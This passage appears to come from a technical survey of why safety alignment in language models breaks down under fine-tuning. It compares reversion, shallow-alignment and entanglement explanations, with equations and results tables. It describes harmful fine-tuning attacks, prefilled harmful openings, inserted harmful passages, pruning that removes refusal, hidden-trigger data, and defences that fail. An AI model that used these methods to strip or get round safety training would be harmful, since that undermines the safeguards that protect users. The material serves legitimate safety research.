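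Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured more directly where fine-tuned models end up. They fine-tuned two aligned models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, on 3,000 harmless examples, which they chose for having the largest gradients, for having middling gradients, or at random. A large gradient means the example calls for a large change to the weights. The table gives each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model and from the aligned model, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Before this fine-tuning, that share was 2.1% for Qwen 2.5 and 3.2% for Llama 3.1.

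| Model | Gradients | Distance from base | Distance from aligned | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Middling | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Middling | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

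In both families, the models that ended closer to their base version were also less safe, as the reversion explanation predicts. But the Llama model that lost the most safety was still far closer to its aligned version than to its base version. Bach and colleagues also found that the examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, whose answers are much shorter than an aligned model's usual responses. Some of the movement towards the base model may therefore be a change in answer length and format, with safety lost as a side effect.

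### Two forces during fine-tuning

Dataset sizes say little about what happens from one gradient step to the next. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for this. Their alignment score $S$ is the probability that the model's answer to a randomly drawn prompt counts as aligned, according to some judge. In the simplest case the model answers with a single token and training adjusts each token's score separately. One step of size $\eta$ then changes the score by approximately

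$$\Delta S = \eta\,\pi^+\pi^-\Big[(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)\cdot p \;-\; \pi^+\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 \;+\; \pi^-\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^-)^2\Big].$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the probability of an aligned answer and $\pi^- = 1 - \pi^+$. The list $\tilde\pi^+$ contains each token's probability when the answer is aligned, $\tilde\pi^-$ contains each token's probability when it is not, and $p$ contains each token's share of the new training data.

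The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which is the effect of the new data. It is positive when the data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. Rebound arises because a gradient step lowers the probability of any token that the model produces more often than it appears in the training data. This correction grows as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

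The sums of squares measure this narrowness. If every refusal begins with the same token, that token has probability 1 among the aligned answers, and the sum is $1^2 = 1$. If refusals begin with any of ten tokens equally often, the sum is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. A model that always starts refusals with the same token therefore has ten times as much rebound from its aligned answers as one that uses ten first tokens equally often.

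The factor $\pi^+\pi^-$ multiplies both forces. It is 0.25 when half of the answers are aligned and $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ when 99% are, about 25 times less. This affects the starting-point claim because the rebound force grows as a model becomes more aligned, while the factor multiplying it shrinks. To see the combined effect, suppose that harmful answers begin with one of ten other tokens, each equally likely, and that an attacker trains on the same ten, which gives a driving force of −0.1.

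| Aligned answers | $\pi^+\pi^-$ | Rebound, one refusal | Rebound, ten refusals | $\Delta S/\eta$, one refusal | $\Delta S/\eta$, ten refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.450 | 0.000 | −0.138 | −0.025 |
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.890 | −0.080 | −0.089 | −0.016 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | −0.989 | −0.098 | −0.011 | −0.002 |

With a single refusal, the rebound force is more than twice as strong when 99% of answers are aligned as when 50% are, but the score falls about 13 times more slowly. A model that starts at 99% must also pass through 90% on its way down, so it can't become harmful sooner than an otherwise identical model that starts at 90%, as long as the token probabilities within each group stay fixed. The starting-point claim therefore holds only if safety training changes something besides the share of aligned answers.

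One possible explanation is that the safety training was narrow. With the same invented figures, a model that starts out refusing 99% of the time with one stock phrase falls to 50% after about a third of the training needed to bring a model that starts at 90% with ten varied refusals down to the same level. Safety training that relies on a single stock phrase could therefore produce a model that scores better at first but stops refusing after less harmful fine-tuning.

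Huang and colleagues tested the effect of training on narrower safe answers by pairing one set of harmful requests with four sets of answers, ranging from a single fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. At the same level of safety, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B lost their safety faster after training on narrower answers, whether the later training data was harmful or ordinary instruction data.

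*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reaches a related result using a different method. The study split the damage from each step of further training into a part due to the slope of the loss and a part due to its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small model, on mixtures of narrow and pre-training data, then continued training on pre-training data alone. Curvature accounted for more of the damage when the mixture contained more narrow data. Where the loss curves sharply, even a small step in an unhelpful direction can raise it considerably.

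The full theorem of Huang and colleagues covers answers of any length. It adds a kernel, which describes how much training on one token in one context changes the model's scores in another, and assumes that the kernel stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. That assumption has support for short runs of supervised fine-tuning but may fail at industrial scale. The theorem also does not yet extend to DPO or RLHF. Nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large model, so the experiments show only that models behave as the theory predicts.

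The formula also explains Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers does comparatively little harm. If the new data matches what the model already produces, the driving and rebound forces cancel exactly, and the model does not change on average.

Huang and colleagues take the word "rebound" from Ji and colleagues, but the force they describe does not pull models towards their pre-training. Their formula has no term for pre-training data, which affects the force only by shaping the probabilities and the kernel. If aligned and non-aligned answers are equally narrow, the force disappears at a score of 50%, whatever the base model's score was. The force also acts on misaligned models, pushing them back towards alignment.

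### A direction that leads back

If models revert to an earlier state, their activations should move in a predictable direction. Poppi and Lukas (2026) looked for this direction in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*. They suppose that a long early phase of training settles a model into a dominant pattern of behaviour, and that alignment moves it only a short way from that pattern. They use the model's training history to derive a reversion direction, $v_{\text{rev}}$, which points in activation space from the aligned model back towards a reference point that represents the earlier behaviour.

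Poppi and Lukas then fine-tuned aligned models on harmless data and compared the drift in their activations with this direction. The cosine similarity was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. Squaring these values gives the share of the drift's squared length that lies along the direction, which rose from about 18% to 42%. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. However, many meaningful directions would exceed that threshold, because activations in real models vary much more along some directions than others.

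Blocking the movement is a stronger test. When Poppi and Lukas stopped the activations from drifting along $v_{\text{rev}}$, the cosine at step 100 fell from 0.648 to −0.211, and the harmfulness rate fell from 19.0% to 8.5%. The models still learned the new task almost as well. So in this setting, movement along the direction causes part of the harm.

This leaves open why the direction matters. The direction from an aligned model back to its earlier version probably overlaps with the refusal direction, because much of what alignment adds is refusal. Blocking movement along it might preserve safety only because it protects refusal, which the contrast explanation would also predict. Poppi and Lukas do not claim that $v_{\text{rev}}$ is the only safety direction, or that they have observed the dominant pattern itself.

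Evidence from the weights is weaker. Bach and colleagues subtracted the aligned model's weights from the base model's to get the direction back to the base model, and compared it with the gradients of individual training examples. They looked only at the weights that alignment had changed most. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients pointed more towards the base model, but the correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41, and the middle layers showed no such effect.

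There is also evidence that safety can fail without the model reverting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *AsFT* that safety deteriorated rapidly when they changed the weights at right angles to the line in weight space between an unaligned and an aligned model. These changes evidently led to a state that resembled neither the aligned model nor the earlier one, so reverting towards pre-training cannot be the only way that fine-tuning does damage.

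### Where reversal should stop

If reversion is the main cause, a model that loses its safety training should end up behaving much like its base model, and the safety training should wear off more slowly as the model nears that point. What the model can then do depends on what it learned in pre-training, so changing the pre-training data would also change which behaviors return.

A model can behave like the base model again and still differ from it. Huang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B varying amounts of safety training, reversed it until the safety score returned to its starting value, and then measured the probability the model assigned to the original safe answers. In one series of runs, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training. After reversal, it was −1.152 for the model with the least safety training and −1.041 for the one with the most. For the latter,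 the probability of a typical token had risen from about 25% to 35%. The same pattern appeared with two other random seeds.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also reports signs that models keep much of their safety knowledge after harmless fine-tuning. In two model families, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting the model's answer with a few apologetic words recovered much of the lost safety without any training. Those words contain no knowledge about safety, so that knowledge must still have been in the model. A reverted model thus seems to behave like its base version while keeping much of what it learned about safety, which a simple return to pre-training does not explain.

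Harmful fine-tuning can also make a model more harmful than its base model. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, every model became far more harmful under at least one attack than the base version of Mistral 7B was before any attack, though partly because that base model followed instructions badly. Any harm beyond the base model's own tendencies has to come from the attacker's data, because reverting towards earlier training would reduce it.

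Unlike the contrast explanation, the reversion explanation does not require a separation between good and bad answers. On this view, any later training could let a model revert, which fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that ordinary instruction data weakens refusals. Reversion should also occur in behaviour unrelated to safety, and Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found rebound in models that had learned to write positive film reviews.

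These predictions do not support the starting-point claim, which is meaningful only for levels of harm above the base model's own. Above that level, the pull towards pre-training hinders the attacker, whether or not they started from an aligned model. Reversion can explain why an aligned model loses its safety quickly. But for an aligned model to reach such a level with less training than the base model, safety fine-tuning would have to leave behind something that helps the attacker, and the theory of elasticity includes nothing like that.

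## The view that safety training changes too little to last

The best-known version of the shallowness explanation comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. After a harmful opening, the aligned model continues much as the base model would.

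The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product,

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.9, which gives 0.45. Safety training can bring the product down to 0.0009 by cutting only the first factor, to 0.001. The model then passes ordinary safety tests, but anything that restores the first factor brings back the whole answer.

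### Where aligned and base models differ

To measure this, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $t$ they gave an aligned model $A$ and its base model $B$ the request and the answer so far, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

$$d_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_A(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_B(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

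For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, $d_t$ was much larger over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. The later tokens had also changed, but less. Lin and colleagues had earlier seen the difference fade in ordinary answers, so the pattern is probably not specific to safety training.

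The opening of an answer matters for safety because it largely determines the rest. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base Llama model start with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had evidently learned in pre-training that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Conversely, the aligned model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty.

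Harmful fine-tuning also acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at those tokens because the model gave compliant openings very low probability. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. A chat model is likely to open its helpful answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while answers in task data usually have no such opening. This mismatch produces large gradients at the positions where refusals begin. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the harmfulness rate to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Starting the run with smaller updates kept the final rate at 3.8%.

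### Why training stops at the opening

Part of the reason is the training data. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to write one that starts harmfully and then refuses. In RLHF the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from. Preference data may add to the problem, since *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that preferred answers are often distinguished by their early tokens.

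Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that better data of the usual kind would not help, because the objective itself rewards nothing deeper. Let $H_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens. Position $t$ then contributes

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(H_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Once the opening has settled whether an answer is harmful, this is true of every later token. Young's remedy is an extra penalty for failing to recover from a harmful opening. The argument is purely theoretical, and its account of where training ends up treats the parameters for each position as separate. In a real model all positions share the same weights,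 so training on the opening can also change what comes later.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and DPO have little to correct once a refusal is under way, because the base model already predicts the rest of it well. The paper calls this tendency to continue an answer in the way it began "autoregressive consistency". It proves that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the sensitivity of its output probabilities to its token scores stays below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, which is 0.14 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But in the two base Llama models tested, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, where the limit is 1, which every model satisfies. The measurements therefore broadly support the mechanism, but the 0.14 limit applies to a much more predictable model than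 the ones tested.

### Deeper refusals and protected openings

If shallowness is the problem, there are two obvious remedies, and Qi and colleagues tried both. First, they trained the aligned Llama model further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to break off and refuse. This training increased the divergence from the base model at later positions. When the model's answer was started with five harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

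The second remedy protects the opening while someone fine-tunes the model. It multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-b_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_A(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $b_t$ sets how strict the constraint is. The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, the weight is about 0.02 under the strictest setting and 0.89 under the loosest. Training therefore almost stops changing the opening but goes on changing the rest of the answer.

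The table gives the share of harmful answers after six kinds of fine-tuning. The last column shows the results for the original model when it is fine-tuned with the constraint and with smaller steps at the start of the run.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | After recovery training | Opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
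| Harmful only with a hidden trigger (trigger present) | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated the accidental loss of safety caused by training on harmless data, but more than half of the answers were still harmful after deliberate attacks. Protecting the opening of the answer worked far better. With the loose setting at every position, training on harmful examples still raised the rate of harmful answers to 86.2%, so the protection comes almost entirely from constraining the first five tokens. The strict setting at every position kept the rate to 0.5%, but the model learned almost nothing from the mathematics data.

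The constraint works only if the person fine-tuning the model applies it, and someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to. It can also fail when it is applied. *Attack via Overfitting* reports a success rate of 92.11% in a 2025 test against a Llama 2 model protected by this defence.

### Small regions and thin wrappers

Two older studies looked for shallowness inside the model rather than along the answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight $W_{ij}$ in the Llama 2 chat models by

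$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|,$$

an estimate of how much the loss $L$ would change if that weight were zero. They computed one score on refusals and another on ordinary answers, then removed weights that ranked high on the first but not on the second. Removing less than 3% of the weights brought the attack success rate close to 100%, while average accuracy on six ability tests stayed above 50%, against 58% originally. A second method, which splits each weight matrix into simpler components called ranks, gave a similar result with about 2.5% of the ranks. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so these rates probably overstate the harm.

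Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the small safety region during fine-tuning would preserve safety. They froze up to 67% of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety. After fine-tuning on ten ordinary instruction examples, the attack success rate was 23% with freezing and 53% without. After a hundred examples, it was 89% with freezing and 94% without. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. If so, the region's small size cannot be the whole reason that reversal takes so little training, because fine-tuning can undo safety training without altering the region.

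Later work has kept the finding but drawn narrower conclusions from it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a result by Li and Kim that safety training relies on only a small fraction of neurons. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular but warns that this does not mean safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

The idea that fine-tuning may make only a small addition to a model goes back to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small models and artificial tasks so they could check what fine-tuning had changed. In one task, they taught a model to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, on data where b often appeared exactly once more than a. The model could get those answers right by counting a and adding one. If it had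 rarely practised counting b before fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count a. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a "wrapper" around an intact capability.

They also tested language models that write short stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model put them in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model whose pre-training data contained no twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model included twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%.

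The first model's advantage came from having learned about twists in pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show that suppressing a behaviour makes it easier to restore. To support the starting-point claim, the experiment would need a control model that had learned about twists but had never been trained to avoid them.

If safety training changes a model only a little, the change should also be easy to restore. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a Llama 2 chat model whose rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 96% after fine-tuning. The researchers had already extracted part of what alignment had added to the model, and reapplying it restored much of the lost safety without further training.

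### Harm that begins later in an answer

Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is the wrong target. If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, a harmful passage anywhere in an answer can lead them to produce more harmful text. When the team inserted short harmful passages at random points in refusals, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully more than 75% of the time, despite the safe opening.

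They then gave the Llama model one of three kinds of extra safety training. The first trained it on ordinary refusals. The second trained it to recover from harmful openings, as in the work of Qi and colleagues. The third trained it to recover from harmful passages inside a refusal, using whichever of 32 positions made a harmful continuation most likely. The table gives attack success rates for harmful text of 25 and 100 tokens.

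| Extra safety training | Opening, 25 | Opening, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from inserted passages | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more ordinary refusals gave little protection, so the benefit came from the kind of example rather than the amount of safety training. Learning to recover from harmful openings carried over only partly to harmful passages in the middle of a response, and neither kind of recovery training worked well against long harmful openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found the same limit with much longer openings. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma 2 model with recovery training refused about half the time, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

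The models' recognition of harm seems to go deeper than their refusals, but it fails to make them stop. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's activations there. From these, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families, and the defence built on it still worked after harmful fine-tuning.

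Lyu and colleagues' attacks did not change the model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. They suggest a weakness in protecting the first five tokens. Fine-tuning under that constraint can still change the rest of the answer almost freely, so a model could keep opening with a refusal while becoming easier to redirect later in the answer.

### Where shallowness and contrast disagree

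If safety training fails because it changes too little, training that affects later tokens and covers more kinds of answers should make harmful fine-tuning harder. If it fails because it sharpens a contrast, more thorough training should sharpen that contrast further and make harmful fine-tuning easier.

Results from the recovery-trained Llama model support the view that safety training is too shallow to last. After fine-tuning on the same harmful examples, 55.2% of its answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% for the original. Huang and colleagues' finding that models lose safety more slowly after training on varied safe answers also supports this view. But the Llama evidence is thin because it comes from one model and measures harm after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, not how much fine-tuning it takes to reach a fixed level of harm. A somewhat longer attack might close the gap. Against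 the hidden trigger, the advantage was small, and it disappeared when fine-tuning began with smaller steps (83.6% for the recovery-trained model, 80.5% for the original). The team also did not measure separation inside the model. Recovery training may have taught it to refuse in more situations without sharpening the contrast, in which case the result is only weak evidence against the contrast explanation.

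Shallowness accounts well for cheap reversal. If refusal depends mostly on a few opening tokens, a few gradient steps can remove it, and the abilities underneath are still there to use. It gives no reason why safety training would leave a model worse off than no safety training. An attacker who strips away a thin layer is back at the model without it, and any further harm costs what it would have cost from there:

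$$C(A, h) \approx C(B, h) + r,$$

where $r$ is the cost of removing the layer. The starting-point claim needs $r$ to be negative. Shallowness implies only that it is small, perhaps too small to detect against the variation between random seeds.

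## The view that safety is entangled with the rest of the model

If safety is entangled with a model's other abilities, an attacker can't remove or reverse what safety training adds without also changing those abilities. This contradicts West and Aydin, who describe an attacker reversing one contrast while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Researchers mostly test the idea by looking for a "safety subspace", a limited set of directions in weight space or activation space that carries only safety. Several defences rely on the assumption that one exists, because a developer who located it could prevent later training from changing it.

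### Looking for a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched for a safety subspace in five open Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's values $W_0$ from the aligned model's values $W_A$ and split the difference into directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. If alignment mainly adds safety, the top directions are the most likely to form a safety subspace.

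The team fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the weights from one of these runs and $P_k$ the projection onto the top $k$ directions. The team built models with the weights

$$W_A + P_k \Delta_T,$$

which keep only the part of the fine-tuning that lies in the candidate subspace. For comparison, they kept the same number of randomly chosen directions. The table shows what happened when they kept half of the directions. Harm is the average grade, from 1 to 5, of the harmfully trained model's answers to harmful requests. Accuracy is the share of school mathematics problems that the mathematically trained model solved.

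| Model | Harm before | Top half | Random half | Full update | Accuracy before | Top half | Random half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 4.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 3.41 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
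| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 2.12 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Harmful updates were no more concentrated in the top directions than mathematical updates were. But the top directions had more effect than random ones on both harm and accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in general is sensitive to these directions, and that they are not specific to safety.

The figures support this only in part. In Llama 2 7B, the top half of the directions produced 52% of the full rise in harm, and a random half produced 21%. For accuracy, the shares were 60% and 50%, a much smaller difference. The two smaller Qwen models show a similar tendency. The top directions may therefore matter more for safety than for arithmetic, although they clearly matter for both.

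In another experiment, the team mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, making up 20% of the total, and removed the part of the update that lay in the top directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, while accuracy fell faster. If harm were concentrated in the top directions, harmfulness should have fallen faster than accuracy. Working on one layer at a time did no better.

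The team also compared the main directions of whole updates with one another. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are the main directions of two updates, $k_V$ and $k_W$ in number, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

which is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_V^\top Q_W$. One would expect alignment and harmful fine-tuning to overlap most, since they change safety in opposite ways. In fact the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most, and every pair overlapped more than chance would produce.

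Part of this may come from the experimental design, because the harmful and mathematical runs both started from the aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base model. But the design cannot explain why, when the team trained base models on safe answers alone, the resulting safety update overlapped more with later mathematical training than with later harmful training. This safety training was weak, however, lowering the harm grade of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, so the update may encode little safe behavior.

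### How a refusal direction can still exist

Ponkshe and colleagues made a similar comparison of activations, using 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics prompts. They conclude that models do not separate safe from unsafe material internally.

A high overlap doesn't rule out a direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, two clouds of dots on the left and right of a sheet of paper both spread across the same two dimensions, so their overlap is 1, yet a straight line can separate them perfectly. The team's conclusion about activations therefore goes further than the test allows. The high overlap is also compatible with the results of Zhou, Yu and colleagues, whose classifiers reliably distinguished malicious questions from ordinary ones.

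Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a refusal direction changes whether a model refuses. They regard this as local control, meaning that some direction strongly influences refusal at certain layers in one version of a model. This does not imply that the direction represents only safety, or that it stays the same when the weights change.

The evidence is mixed on whether the refusal direction stays the same during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction drifts during ordinary instruction fine-tuning and that limiting the drift preserves safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which researchers find the direction. Yet the original direction still worked in a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data,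 where building it back into the weights cut the score of one automated jailbreak from 31 to 4.

Evidence on side effects conflicts with the entanglement view. If safety and ability used the same machinery, removing safety should damage ability, but Arditi and colleagues removed refusal with almost no loss of ability. *SafeSeek* (2026) similarly reports that removing a very small set of components destroyed the model's safety but lowered its score on a common-sense test only from 53.9% to 52.5%.

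*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) takes a middle position. Its experiments moved weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts. Moving MLP weights, which process each token separately, transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as moving attention weights, which carry information between tokens. Moving only some MLP blocks gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than moving all of them. Refusal therefore has a rough location, but its parts also interact.

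These findings are easier to reconcile if refusal depends on less of the network than safety as a whole does. A model may use much of its network to recognise harm but only a small part of it to refuse.

### Few directions, but perhaps not separate ones

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account based on gradients. It reports that a few directions account for most of the gradients from safety examples (a low-rank subspace), while gradients from useful tasks spread over many more. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the gradient from a single refusal example closely matched the average over a whole batch, which would explain why one example could repair a model.

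Both results can be true because they describe different things. A gradient shows which way some examples push the weights at one moment, while the alignment update that Ponkshe and colleagues studied is the total effect of a developer's training, much of which has nothing to do with safety. The small number of directions that serve safety may also serve other purposes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that safety gradients and utility gradients often point in partly opposite directions, so training for usefulness can work against safety.

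The two accounts have different implications for defences. Ponkshe and colleagues expect that filtering out particular directions will rarely reduce harm without a similar loss of ability. Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the part of each task gradient that conflicted with safety, and report that the models kept their task performance and nearly all of their safety, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial.

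Other tests have had mixed results. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a subspace defence that kept harmful answers close to their original level with up to 20% harmful data, while the model still learned its new task. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different one, SaLoRA, which preserved refusals well during harmless fine-tuning. When 5% of the data was explicitly harmful, attacks still succeeded 84% of the time on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model, compared with 94% to 96% without the defence. Entanglement does not make every such method fail, but success on harmless data is weak evidence that a defence will withstand deliberate attacks.

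### Why harmless updates can bend towards safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, accept that a few directions matter most for safety, but argue that later training cannot be relied on to stay out of them. They measure the loss of a safety skill by how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the aligned model. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, this loss is about

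$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's probabilities on safety examples respond to small changes in the weights. The directions of weight change that produce the strongest response form the sensitive subspace.

If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, very little of the movement would lie in that subspace. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random direction has on average a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length in any fixed $d$-dimensional subspace. With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, the fraction is one millionth. But harmless fine-tuning often weakens safety, so its direction is evidently not random.

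Springer and colleagues explain the damage with what they call the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all of the sensitivity lies in a few directions, along which a small movement does a lot of damage.
2. Initial orthogonality: the new task's gradient at first has almost no component along those directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the curvature of the new task's loss turns its gradient towards them.

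If $g$ is the initial gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss, the weights after training time $t$ have moved by

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

The first term can miss the sensitive subspace entirely while the second leads into it.

An invented model with two weights shows how training on a new task can start to change a weight that safety depends on. The new task uses weight $a$, safety depends on weight $b$, and both start at 0. The task's loss is $-a + c\,ab$. At the start this loss has no slope along $b$, so training changes only $a$. Once $a$ has grown, the slope along $b$ is $ca$, so training moves $b$ too. After time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $-ct^2/2$. If the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, it has then risen to about $\lambda c^2 t^4/8$.

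This is the quartic law, under which the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. In general the lower bound is about $\gamma^2t^4/8$, where $\gamma$ measures the coupling and equals $c\sqrt{\lambda}$ in the example. (The published corollary includes a further factor of $\lambda$, which counts the sensitivity twice under the formal definition of $\gamma$.) If the loss follows the law exactly, doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen. A loss of 0.01 after 100 steps would then grow to 0.16 after 200 and 0.81 after 300, so testing the model at step 100 would give a developer little warning.

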